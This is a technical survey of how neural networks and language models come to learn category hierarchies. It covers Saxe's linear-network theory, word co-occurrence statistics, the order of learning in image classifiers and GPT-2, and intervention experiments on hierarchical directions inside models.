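The singular values are 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1, the square roots of 7, 3, 1 and 1. One of the table's strongest modes separates animals from plants, even though the table has no row for "is an animal".

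### Why strong modes come first

Let a be the strength that a mode has reached in the network so far. Saxe and colleagues showed that it grows at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ, where the constant τ sets the unit of time. Starting from a small value a₀, the strength at time t is

a(t) = s exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

This is an S-shaped curve. The error signal for each layer passes through the other layer, so a mode that is still weak in both layers hardly grows at first. Once it has some strength it grows quickly, and it levels off as it approaches s. If a mode starts at a small strength ε and counts as learned when it is within ε of its final value, the learning time is approximately

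t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

With ε = 0.01, the network learns what all living things share in about 2.1τ, the difference between animals and plants in 3.0τ, and the differences within each pair in 4.6τ.

In a single-layer network, by contrast, each mode grows at the rate (s − a)/τ, so all modes cover the same fraction of the distance to their final strength in the same time. The table shows how much of its final strength each mode has reached. The two-layer network starts at 0.01 and the single-layer network at zero.

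| Time | Two layers: all living things | Two layers: animal or plant | Two layers: within a pair | One layer: every mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 43% | 16% | 7% | 63% |
| 2τ | 99% | 86% | 36% | 86% |
| 3τ | 100% | 99% | 80% | 95% |

Both networks end up with the same answers, but only the two-layer network goes through a stage where it separates animals from plants while barely separating canaries from salmon.

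This order of learning produces temporary mistakes. The network's score for "salmon flies" is the sum of the contributions from each mode. After training, the mode for living things contributes 0.25, the mode for animals another 0.25, and the mode that separates canary from salmon −0.5, for a correct total of zero. But the network learns the positive contributions first, so the score rises to about 0.3 at 1.8τ and then falls back, although the training data contains no example of a salmon flying. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's false beliefs, such as thinking that worms have bones. In a single-layer network that starts from zero, the contributions grow in proportion, so the score stays at zero.

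### From one table to trees in general

A hand-made table of four items could be a special case, so Saxe and colleagues also analysed randomly generated data. The items are the leaves of a tree. For each property, they flipped a coin at the top and passed the result down the branches, with a small chance of reversing it at each link. With two levels of branching and a 10 percent chance of reversal, two items with the same parent agree on 82 percent of their properties on average, while items from different main branches agree on 70 percent. For any regular tree of this kind, they proved that the modes follow the branches and that the modes' singular values fall from the top of the tree to the bottom. If every node has the same number of branches, the learning time grows exponentially with depth.

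They also worked out when a network can find a category among irrelevant items and properties. Suppose that a category has K items and L characteristic properties, in a world of N items and M properties. Members have each characteristic property with probability p, and every other combination of item and property occurs with probability q. The coherence of the category is

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KL / √(NM)

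The network learns a category only if its coherence, C, is greater than 1. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor equals 1. In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category with 40 items and 40 properties then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. A category with 30 of each has a coherence of 0.71, so the network can't distinguish it from noise. This would explain why a network forms a category of dogs, which share many properties, but not one of red things that cannot swim.

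The theory does not always predict that a network learns the broadest categories first. In the randomly generated trees, the middle or "basic" level does not have the advantage that Rosch and colleagues found in people. Saxe and colleagues point out that the evidence for this advantage typically comes from naming tasks at an older age, whereas infants do seem to separate broad kinds first. They also found a kind of data in which the middle level is strongest. An example has eight species in two kingdoms, with two classes per kingdom and two species per class. The similarity is 0.6 within a class and 0 between kingdoms. If the similarity between the two classes in a kingdom is 0.2, the squared strengths of the modes are in the ratio 2.0 for kingdom, 1.2 for class and 0.4 for species. If it is −0.2, the ratio is 1.2 to 2.0 to 0.4, and the network learns the classes first. The order therefore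 depends on how similar the categories are at each level, which a tree diagram does not show.

### What the model says about representations

In the middle layer of the two-layer network, an item's position along a mode is its value in the mode's pattern times √a. The items therefore spread out in stages. All four start close together, then the animals move away from the plants, and finally the members of each pair separate. Saxe and colleagues also use an item's value in the pattern to measure how typical it is. A bird with many of the properties typical of birds lies further out along the axis that separates birds from fish.

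Several of the senses of priority from the first section coincide in this model. A mode with a larger singular value is learned earlier, takes up more of the middle layer and has more effect on the output. In the middle layer, the distinction between animals and plants counts 1.73 times as much towards the similarities between items as the distinction between canary and salmon, while in the output it counts 3 times as much. Even in this simple network, then, measuring the middle layer would understate how strongly the broad distinction shows in the output.

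How the middle layer represents items also depends on the network's initial weights. Many pairs of weight matrices give the same outputs, and most of them do not arrange the items neatly by similarity. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data. When both networks started from small random weights, the similarities between items in their middle layers ended up nearly identical. When both started from large weights, the networks gave the same answers, but the similarities differed. The data alone therefore do not guarantee a hierarchical representation.

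The solution also assumes uncorrelated inputs, which, unlike images, give the network no hint that a canary is more like a salmon than like an oak. And a linear network cannot make the meaning of one word depend on another, which a language model does all the time.

### Hierarchy from word counts

Language models learn from text and never see a table of properties. Nava and Wyart therefore started from pairs of words. Let P(i, j) be the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P(i)P(j) what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. They measured the association between two words as

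M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

The value is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and never more than 2. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a vector by learning to predict the words around it. Earlier theoretical work had shown that these vectors approximately store the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the words that M only scales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. Patterns with larger eigenvalues contribute more to the word vectors.

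Nava and Wyart computed M from English Wikipedia and compared it with distance in WordNet, counted in links. *Bird* is one link from *animal*, two from *fish* and four from *tree*. On average, the association falls with the distance d roughly as

f(d) = 1.967 exp(−1.235 d)

so each extra link reduces it to about 29 percent of its previous value. For the four words *bird*, *fish*, *tree* and *flower*, this gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for two animals or two plants, and 0.014 for an animal and a plant. The eigenvalues follow by addition and subtraction.

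| Pattern | Bird | Fish | Tree | Flower | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four alike | + | + | + | + | 1.967 + 0.166 + 0.028 = 2.16 |
| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.028 = 2.11 |
| Bird against fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 |
| Tree against flower | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 |

The order is again from broad to narrow, but the gaps are small, because most of each eigenvalue comes from a word's association with itself. The full theory also includes the words for the parent categories, *organism*, *animal* and *plant*. Adding them raises the first two eigenvalues to 3.47 and 2.71 and leaves the two narrow ones at 1.80. *Animal* occurs often with both *bird* and *fish*, so it strengthens the contrast with plants.

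Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds in any perfectly regular tree in which association is positive and falls with distance. The leading pattern has the same sign for all words. Among the remaining patterns, the strongest one for each split is weaker the lower the split is in the tree. The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the two branches below a node leaves all distances unchanged, so M cannot mix the contrast between those branches with the other contrasts.

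Real word counts are noisy, but two patterns stay separate if the noise is small compared with the gap between their eigenvalues. The bird–fish and tree–flower patterns have equal eigenvalues, so even slight noise can blend them into a pattern that separates birds and trees from fish and flowers. A researcher who looked at individual directions in a model's vectors might therefore miss a hierarchy that is present in the space those directions together span.

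### Tests on word vectors and Gemma

For this reason, Nava and Wyart compared whole groups of patterns. They selected 11,735 words with a clear main sense and kept only one parent where WordNet gave several. They then sampled 15-word trees from this hierarchy, in which every word above the bottom level has two children. For each tree, they measured the overlap between the k leading patterns predicted by the formula for f(d) and the k leading patterns in the actual vectors. Two unrelated groups of k patterns would overlap by k/15 on average.

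They did this for word2vec-style vectors computed from the Wikipedia counts and for the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. Both matched the prediction better than shuffled vectors did. One control gave each word the vector of a random word from the whole vocabulary. A stricter one shuffled only the 15 vectors within a tree, which preserves any general resemblance among animal words but destroys their places in the hierarchy. The result also held when a power law replaced the exponential formula.

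The tests cover a small and unusually regular part of WordNet, though. Only 21 words had enough descendants to head a 15-word tree. Another test used 144 seven-word trees, most of which beat the stricter control. The symmetry argument holds only approximately for irregular trees, and the theory doesn't cover ambiguous words such as *bat*.

Nava and Wyart reproduced the right angles of Park and colleagues in a co-occurrence model, using artificial word vectors built from f(d). The angles scatter more in this model than in Gemma. The claim that they come from co-occurrence alone needs some care, because the artificial vectors get their tree from WordNet. The text contributes only the finding that association falls steadily with distance in that tree. The test on the Wikipedia vectors is more independent, because those vectors come from the counts themselves and WordNet is used only to check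 them.

### Predicting the next word

Word2vec learns from nearby words on both sides, whereas a language model learns by predicting what comes next. Researchers knew before the current theories that this kind of prediction can also teach categories. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* describes three kinds of network trained on over five million words of speech to children, all of which learned meaningful relationships among 720 test words.

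Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, identified the matrix that plays the role of the property table in this kind of training. Its rows are words and its columns are contexts, meaning the text so far. They set each entry to 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise, then subtract each column's average. Words that can follow the same contexts have similar rows. In a simplified model where each context has its own freely adjustable vector, the word and context vectors come to reflect the singular value decomposition of this matrix.

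With a squared-error objective, the equations are the same as those for Saxe's two-layer network, and each mode's learning time is proportional to 1/s. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, for which no such formula is available, but in simulations the strongest modes still grew first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". It could tell animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned finer classes, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes.

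The strongest distinctions in the data are not always the broadest. In another example, Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained an image classifier on 100 examples each of two common classes and ten each of two rare ones. When common classes are R times as frequent as rare ones, the theory gives a singular value of √R for distinctions among common classes, √((R + 1)/2) for common against rare, and 1 for distinctions among rare classes. With R = 10, these are 3.16, 2.35 and 1, so the narrow distinction between the two common classes should be learned before the broader one between common and rare. In the experiment, the classifier separated the common classes first and the rare ones last. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis reweighted the examples to make all the singular values equal, a simplified model learned all the distinctions at the same time. A language model might likewise learn to tell dogs from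 cats before it learns to tell molluscs from arthropods, because people write more about pets.

In ordinary text, many of the strongest distinctions are grammatical rather than taxonomic. On simplified versions of a collection of children's stories and of Wikipedia text, individual modes were hard to interpret, but combinations of the first five to seven picked out recognisable groups, mainly grammatical ones such as past-tense verbs, proper names and prepositions. In the children's stories, these groups formed a hierarchy in which two modes identified verbs, a third separated past from present tense, and another picked out forms ending in *-ing*. The theory predicts a hierarchy of whatever distinctions help to predict the next word, whether they concern grammar, kinds of living things or something else.

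It also assumes that word vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. Gemma-2B's vectors have far fewer, so it cannot give each mode its own direction. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that such a model keeps only the strongest modes, and a small experiment with squared error supported this. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* reports the same result for linear networks whose middle layer is too narrow. A model with too few dimensions would then lose weak distinctions.

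### Is the hierarchy useful or only inherited?

Park and colleagues explain the geometry by its function, which is to let a model switch from bird to fish while keeping the category "animal" fixed. Nava and Wyart instead attribute it to the statistics of text, writing that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

Other regular shapes in word vectors support the statistical explanation. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explains that pairs such as *king* and *queen* form parallelograms because attributes such as gender influence which words occur together. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation for why the names of the months form a circle. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are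 in the year, and the paper proves that this is enough to produce the circle in word2vec-style vectors.

Karkada and colleagues then deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together. The month vectors still formed a circle, as long as they had a moderate number of dimensions. The use of many other words also varies with the season, so a month's position can be recovered from how often it appears with those words. By the same reasoning, a model could probably place *robin* among the birds without ever reading that a robin is a bird, because both words occur with *nest*, *feather* and *egg*. A model that inherited its categories from text may therefore have learned the many regularities that those categories summarise, rather than copied explicit statements about them.

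The two explanations are compatible because one concerns where the structure came from and the other what it does now. Saxe's network shows how both can be true. Its categories come entirely from correlations in the data, and it learns them because each one reduces its errors. Suppose we then teach the network that canaries have a new property x by changing only the weights from the middle layer to a new output. The network will also assign x to other items, to the extent that their representations resemble the canary's. At time τ, when its categories are still crude, it gives the salmon a score of 0.82 and the oak 0.56, against 1 for the canary. After full training, the scores are 0.37 and 0.14. The network extends the new fact more to another animal than to a plant, and less to both as its categories sharpen, without a separate mechanism for reasoning about categories.

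The statistical explanation weakens the case that the right angles in Gemma are a sign that it computes with a hierarchy. The inner layers do the computing, so they would be a better place to look for one. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma and a small Llama model single words such as "Animal" and examined the middle layer. The predicted patterns were stronger there than in the shuffled controls, but much weaker than in the unembedding vectors. They tested only one layer and gave each word without a surrounding sentence, so a clearer hierarchy might appear in other layers or in full sentences, such as a question that requires the model to work out what kind of thing a robin is.

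## Are broad categories learned before narrow ones?

Saxe and colleagues proved that a simple linear network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones when its data form a regular tree, because the broad distinctions are stronger in such data and stronger distinctions take less time to learn. Other researchers have tested saved copies of image classifiers and language models from different points in training, and have mostly found the same order. It is less clear what this order means, because broad answers are easier to get right and broad categories usually have more examples. A program that only stores examples can also appear to learn classes first.

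### Image classifiers

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, followed several image classifiers as they learned ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels taken from WordNet. (A hypernym is the word for a parent category.) The networks trained only on the narrow labels. To score them on broad categories, the researchers looked up the parent of each label a network chose. A network that mistook a spitz for a bulldog would still be scored as correct for recognizing an animal.

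Broad accuracy can never be lower than narrow accuracy when scored this way, so the comparison needs a control. Malashin and colleagues divided the labels into 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others, then made three random groups of the same sizes. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, took 6 epochs, or passes through the training photographs, to reach 95 percent of its final accuracy on the real groups, and 64 epochs on the random groups.

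By the sixth epoch, the network was sorting about 93 percent of photographs into the right real group. On the random groups, 95 percent of the final score is only 83 percent accuracy. Reaching that accuracy requires predicting the exact label about 70 percent of the time, because a wrong label falls in the right random group only 44 percent of the time. ResNet-50 therefore separated animals from artefacts long before it could reliably identify the specific animal.

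The same order holds further down the hierarchy. The table shows how many epochs ResNet-50 needed to reach 95 percent of its final accuracy on animal photographs.

| Number of animal groups | WordNet groups | Random groups of the same sizes | Random time divided by WordNet time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 96 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 20 | 109 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 | 4.6 |
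| 18 | 48 | 114 | 2.4 |

Three other networks showed the same pattern on ImageNet. It was weaker on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in which each broad category has only five narrow labels. At every stage that Malashin and colleagues checked, probes on the upper layers did better than probes on the lower ones for both broad and narrow labels. This counts against one possible explanation of the pattern, that the early layers finish learning first and are good enough for broad categories.

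Animals look more like each other than like furniture, and photographs of them often share backgrounds such as grass. The random groups used as a control break up this visual resemblance as well as the taxonomy, so the control doesn't rule out that the network may have learned what animal photographs look like before it learned anything about the categories themselves.

### Early structure can fade

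Malashin and colleagues also compared the distances between classes inside ResNet-50 with their distances in WordNet. In the upper layers, the correlation rose quickly during the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined.

The decline is consistent with a known effect called neural collapse. If training continues after a classifier fits its training examples, the classes tend to move towards equal distances from one another, so that dogs end up no closer to cats than to lorries. In a larger network that fitted its training photographs almost perfectly, the hierarchy weakened over time, but the class averages still showed it in the last epoch.

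Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, found a similar rise and fall in small transformers. They used 800 inputs, each made of an identification number, a shade of colour and a variety of shape. The models had to give each input one of eight labels, such as *red circle*. Nothing in the labels showed that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star, yet by epoch 30, inputs with the same colour or shape had similar representations. By epoch 10,000 this similarity had weakened, especially in the larger models.

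A finished network may therefore show less hierarchy than it did halfway through training. Language models seldom see the same text often enough to fit it perfectly, so they may never reach the point where this happens. Gemma's unembedding vectors, at least, still follow WordNet's hierarchy after training.

### Transformers that learn a known hierarchy

In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on 92 sentences about eight living things, such as "robin can fly". The model first learned which words usually follow *can* or *has*, whatever the subject. It then separated plants from animals, trees from flowers, and finally one tree from another. The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves, but the model's probability for "pine has leaves" rose before it fell, which is the kind of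 mistake that Saxe's theory predicts.

*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) used an invented language with no meanings. Every sentence contains one word from each of four categories, in the order M, N, P, Q. N, P and Q each have two halves, and the halves used in a sentence must match, so a word from N₁ requires words from P₁ and Q₁. P and Q also split into quarters that must match, so a word from P₁₁ must be followed by a word from Q₁₁.

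In one model, the vectors for P and Q words formed two clusters by step 24,000. The halves separated by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. These times are approximate because Wang and colleagues read them off two-dimensional pictures of the vectors. They then trained 100 more models and measured how much probability each gave to the correct category, half and quarter for the last word. The probability for the category rose first, then the half, then the quarter.

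Part of that order is guaranteed, because every Q₁₁ word is also a Q₁ word and a Q word, so the probability of the quarter can never exceed that of the half. But if a model learned the quarters first, the three curves would rise together, and they did not. The models' mistakes are better evidence. By step 15,000, one model had seen only Q₁₁ words follow P₁₁ words, but the 40 words it gave the highest probability after a P₁₁ word were the 40 Q words, with all four quarters mixed together, so it had learned that a Q word comes next but not yet which kind.

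### Verb classes in GPT-2

Ordinary text isn't organized this neatly, so Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked at two classes of verbs that call for different kinds of noun. The first class has 35 verbs, such as *give* and *sell*. After "gave away free burritos to the", for example, likely next words include *public* and *family*. The second class has 36 verbs of motion, such as *go* and *walk*. After "goes to the", likely next words include *airport* and *scene*. They tested 450 saved copies of GPT-2 small, an early language model, from a training run of 400,000 steps.

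For each verb, they averaged the model's next-word probabilities over many real sentences. They then compared the resulting distributions P and Q for each pair of verbs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. The divergence is 0 if the model makes the same predictions after both verbs, and 0.69 if the predictions have no word in common. When verbs of the same class start to diverge, the model has learned something about individual verbs. When a verb diverges significantly more from the other class than from its own, the model has learned something about the class.

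The difference between verbs of giving and verbs of motion appeared about 50 training steps before verbs within each class began to diverge. When verbs such as *speak* and *meet* were compared with verbs such as *spray* and *load*, differences between and within the classes began to appear at the same time. Differences between individual verbs did not come first in either comparison, and this held across three training runs with different random starting points.

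But GPT-2 did not always learn the most general rule first. In "the person that they sold the land to", the noun that would normally follow *to* appears at the front. Jian and Manning found that GPT-2 typically learned this pattern around training step 950 for verbs like *speak* and around step 1,900 for verbs like *give*. If it had started with the general rule, it would have applied the pattern to both classes at once. The researchers note that how often each construction occurs may also affect the order.

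### What people learn first

Jones and McClelland cite studies by Frank Keil and by Jean Mandler and colleagues in which children drew broad distinctions, such as living versus non-living, before finer ones. Children also overgeneralise, for example by ascribing legs to animals that have no visible legs. But the three-year-olds in the study by Rosch and colleagues did far better with basic categories such as *cat* than with broader ones.

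The evidence on grammar is also divided. Some researchers have found that young children use many verbs only with nouns or in sentence patterns they have already heard, which suggests that they start from single cases. Others have found that young children can use the structure of a sentence to interpret a verb they have never heard. Children also say things like "you can't happy me", which they are unlikely to have copied from an adult.

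Rubruck, Saxe and Summerfield (2023), in *Learning Dynamics of Semantic Knowledge in Humans and Neural Networks*, tested in a laboratory whether people learn broad categories before narrow ones. They taught 49 adults the properties of pictured planets, using seven properties arranged in a three-level tree. For each planet, participants chose three properties and then saw the right answer. They were most accurate on the top level and least accurate on the bottom one. Of the networks compared with the participants, the closest match to their choices came from those that started from small random weights, which are the ones Saxe's theory predicts will learn in stages.

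The top level is weak evidence, however, because its single property applied to every planet, so participants could get it right by always pressing the same button. The gap between the middle and bottom levels is more informative. The statistical analysis found that accuracy differed between levels, but it did not find a significant difference in how fast accuracy improved at each level.

### How a memoriser can seem to learn classes first

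Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, challenged the inference Jian and Manning drew from GPT-2. They simulated learners that keep a separate tally for each verb and cannot represent a class. On the same kind of test, these learners often seemed to learn classes first.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 words, and each verb makes 50 of them ten times as likely as any of the other 950. Of those 50 words, 10 are common to all verbs, 25 are specific to the verb's class, and 15 are specific to the verb itself. Two verbs then differ on 30 words if they belong to the same class and on 80 if they don't.

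The learner starts with equal probabilities for all words and moves smoothly towards the true ones. A tenth of the way there, the divergence is 0.0011 within a class and 0.0030 between classes. The test for class learning requires only that the divergence be larger between classes than within them, so the learner passes it at once. The test for item learning requires an average divergence above 0.01 within a class, which the learner reaches only when it is more than a third of the way there. The class therefore seems to be learned first, although both differences were present in the same proportion from the start.

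Houghton and Kapatsinski ran this smooth learner 5,400 times with different settings. The classes came first in 85 percent of runs and the individual verbs in 12 percent. They also simulated a learner that sees one word at a time and estimates the probability of word w after a verb as

(count of w + k) / (n + kV)

where n is the number of words seen after that verb, V is the size of the vocabulary and k is a constant that makes the learner more cautious. Suppose two verbs have each appeared once, followed by different words. With k = 0.01, their divergence is already about 0.06, well over the threshold for item learning. With k = 1 it is about 0.0002. Changing k was enough to reverse the order.

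| k | Classes first | Individual verbs first | Tie or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |

Jian and Manning had anticipated the objection and built a memoriser from word counts, in which individual verbs diverged first. But they tried only k = 0.5, the value at which the simulated learner is evenly divided, and their vocabulary was much larger, so the values are not directly comparable. The 50-step lead in GPT-2 could mean that the model learns abstract classes first, or only that single observations change it very little.

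### Telling a category from pooled examples

Dividing each divergence by its final value would improve the comparison. In the worked example, the divergences within and between classes reach half their final values at the same time. In Saxe's two-layer network, the broad distinction reaches half its final value first. GPT-2 may follow the second pattern, since the divergence between verbs of giving and verbs of motion peaked around step 3,000, while verbs within each class kept diverging until the end of training. This is better evidence that classes come first than the 50-step lead, though nobody has checked whether a more realistic memoriser would do the same.

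A stronger test is whether learning about one item changes predictions for another. A learner that keeps separate tallies can't use what it sees after *give* to predict what comes after *sell*. A researcher could teach a model a new verb in one type of sentence and test it in another. The small transformers' mistakes already provide evidence of this kind. After a P₁₁ word, a learner with separate tallies would give every unseen word the same probability, including N and P words. The model that Wang and colleagues examined ranked only Q words at the top, so it must have pooled what it learned from different words.

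Pooling still does not show that a network represents the category itself. Nosofsky's model stores only individual cases and generalises to new ones by similarity. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes a related problem in small transformers that learned from artificial text in which shape was the stable feature of every category. When the researchers swapped features, they found the models had matched sentence patterns to features and had not learned the general rule that shape defines categories.

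Houghton and Kapatsinski doubt that the distinction between examples and abstractions is well defined for a neural network. Part of what a model learns about *give* is what *give* has in common with *sell*, and the same weights may store both this shared information and what is specific to each verb. Researchers can more easily test whether the shared part has effects of its own. If changing it shifts the predictions for every verb in the class, including rare ones, the network has something that works like a category.

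### Do broad categories just have more examples?

How quickly an image classifier learns a category must depend on what the members have in common as well as on the number of examples. In *Hypernym Bias*, ResNet-50 took about ten times as long to learn random groups as real ones with the same number of labels. Smaller groups can even be learned faster. With seven groups, the network needed 20 epochs for animals alone, where groups averaged 57 labels, and 25 for all of ImageNet, where they averaged 143.

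In the other experiments, breadth and frequency are harder to separate. In the invented language, a Q word follows a P word in every sentence, but Q₁₁ follows P₁₁ in only a quarter of them. The narrow rule also has fewer clues, because both the N word and the P word reveal the right half of Q, but only the P word reveals the right quarter. The adults who learned about planets likewise saw the top property on every trial, but each bottom property applied to only one of the four planets.

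Class frequency can reverse the broad-to-narrow order, as it did in the image classifier that Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained on common and rare classes. A broad distinction is therefore learned earlier only if the data don't favour a narrower one. To measure how much earlier a language model learns broad distinctions, researchers could keep the taxonomy fixed and vary how often the training text mentions each branch.

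## Does a model use its category hierarchy when it answers?

The geometry of the output layer and the order of learning show what a network's vectors contain and when the network learns it, but not whether the hierarchy affects the model's answers. To test that, researchers have changed a category inside a model and checked whether the answer changes to match. They have also given models a new fact about one category and checked which other categories the fact spreads to.

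### A direction for each parent category

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* compares what can be read from a model's inner layers with what changes its answers. Sakata and colleagues built trees of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, in which Toyota falls under *automotive company* and the panther under *Carnivora*. They used four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

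For each tree and each level, they estimated a linear map from child to parent. It takes the child's vector s in an earlier layer (layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B) and predicts the parent's vector o in a later one (layer 21):

o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W records how much each number in the later vector changes when a number in the earlier vector changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. Sakata and colleagues then ran the map backwards. For example, they subtracted b from the vector for *France* and applied an approximate inverse of W that keeps only the map's strongest directions. Averaging and scaling to length 1 then gives a direction v that is typical of the vectors of things in France.

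They decoded a child's parent by computing the dot product of the child's vector with each parent's direction, then chose the parent with the highest score. They kept whole branches out of training. For places, they fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

To test for an effect, they changed the child's vector h at every layer:

h → h + β‖h‖ (v_new − v_old)

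Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and β sets the strength of the change. For "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany. The intervention succeeded if *Germany* then had a higher probability than *France*.

A two-dimensional example shows both steps. Suppose the direction for France is (0.71, 0.71), the direction for Germany is (−0.71, 0.71), and the vector for Paris is (3, 1). The Paris vector's dot product is 2.8 with the France direction and −1.4 with the Germany direction, so the decoded parent is France. With β = 1, the intervention moves the vector to about (−1.5, 1). The dot products become −0.3 and 1.7, so the decoded parent becomes Germany. Whether the model's answer also changes depends on what its later layers do with the new vector.

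### How often the answer follows

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of each tree. The classifier is a standard linear one, and the averaging method uses the mean vector of a parent's children as its direction.

| Domain | Correct parent: map | Correct parent: classifier | Successful interventions: map | Successful interventions: classifier | Successful interventions: averaging |
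|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 55% | 67% | 58% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| People | 89% | 63% | 65% | 32% | 10% |
| Organisations | 93% | 72% | 57% | 35% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 57% | 28% | 18% |

The map did better than the classifier even though the classifier's training included some of the test data. Averaging worked poorly, which shows that not every direction associated with a category changes the answer, though Sakata and colleagues did not report results for a random direction of equal size. One successful intervention made the model call the baseball player Hank Aaron a soccer player. An attempt to make it call LeBron James a tennis player failed, and it still called him a basketball player. In the decoding test, the map correctly placed the dolphin in *Cetacea*, the group of whales and dolphins, but chose *fish* over *mammal* at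 the next level up.

These percentages describe relations the model already gets right. Before testing, Sakata and colleagues removed every item whose parent the model failed to pick in a multiple-choice question, which left 1,959 of 4,464 research topics for Llama 3.1 8B. The trees also mix "is a kind of" with "is part of". For example, Tokyo is part of Japan but need not share Japan's properties. Of the five domains, organisms come closest to a taxonomy.

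The scores peaked when the inverse kept about 150 to 250 directions, though these models' vectors have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues also fitted the map on one domain and tested it on another. They could often still decode the parents, but far fewer interventions succeeded, and between some domains almost none did. The directions that change the answer therefore seem to differ between domains.

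Sakata and colleagues nonetheless argue that the domains have a similar structure. They drew a growing ball around each parent's direction and recorded the sizes at which clusters merged and loops appeared. By this measure, the average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns sampled from ordinary text. Some of the difference may come from processing, because the parents' directions had gone through the inverse map and had length 1, while the nouns' vectors came straight from the model.

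### When a category is readable but changing it has little effect

In Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, the map found the correct parent for 80 percent of organisms, but only 12 percent of interventions succeeded. On the same items in the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the map found the correct parent 90 percent of the time, and 65 percent of interventions succeeded. The two models would have looked similar from the decoding results alone. Sakata and colleagues suggest that Qwen's predictions may depend on representations that are not linear.

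How often interventions succeed also depends on the prompt. The 12 percent comes from a multiple-choice prompt that lists the possible parents. With plain sentences of the form "X is a Y", interventions on organisms succeeded 47 percent of the time in Qwen3 14B, while decoding accuracy stayed at 80 percent. For people, intervention success rose from 28 to 78 percent. Perhaps the model answers the multiple-choice prompt by comparing the item with each listed option, and changing the item's own vector barely affects that comparison.

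With the plain prompts, the method that was better for decoding was not always better for intervening. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the map found the correct parent 80 percent of the time and averaging only 48 percent, but interventions succeeded 54 percent of the time with averaging and 47 percent with the map. The same reversal occurred for places. A direction can separate two categories well even if later layers respond more to a different direction.

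### If birds have a property, do robins?

Sakata and colleagues checked only whether the name of the parent changed. People also use categories to draw inferences, though not always strictly. In the psychologist Steven Sloman's 1998 experiments, participants extended new properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agreed that penguins are birds. They may have been judging similarity instead of applying a rule about category membership.

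In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested the two explanations against each other. They asked four models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" *Daxable* is an invented word, so no model could have read which animals are daxable. They used 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, and 2,016 pairs of a category and a non-member. Half of the non-members were those most similar to the category, and half were the least similar. The bee has a similarity to *bird* of 0.92 and the penguin 0.82, on a measure built from people's choices of the odd one out, so similarity alone would give the wrong answer for both.

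The models' answers agreed with category membership 79 to 85 percent of the time. Their tendency to say yes also correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68. Some of this correlation is expected, because members are usually more similar to their category than non-members are. But even among members alone, and among non-members alone, the models were more likely to say yes to the more similar items.

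Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where in the model this judgment arises. This method trains a rotation of the model's vectors to isolate a part that carries one piece of information, here whether the second noun is a kind of the first. They ran the model on a question about birds and orchids, then copied that part of the vector into a run about birds and robins. If the part carries this information, the answer should change from yes to no. In Gemma 2 9B, copying the best such part produced the expected answer 85 percent of the time. Scores were lower when the method had to produce the arbitrary words *chart* and *view* instead of yes and no, so the training cannot impose just any result.

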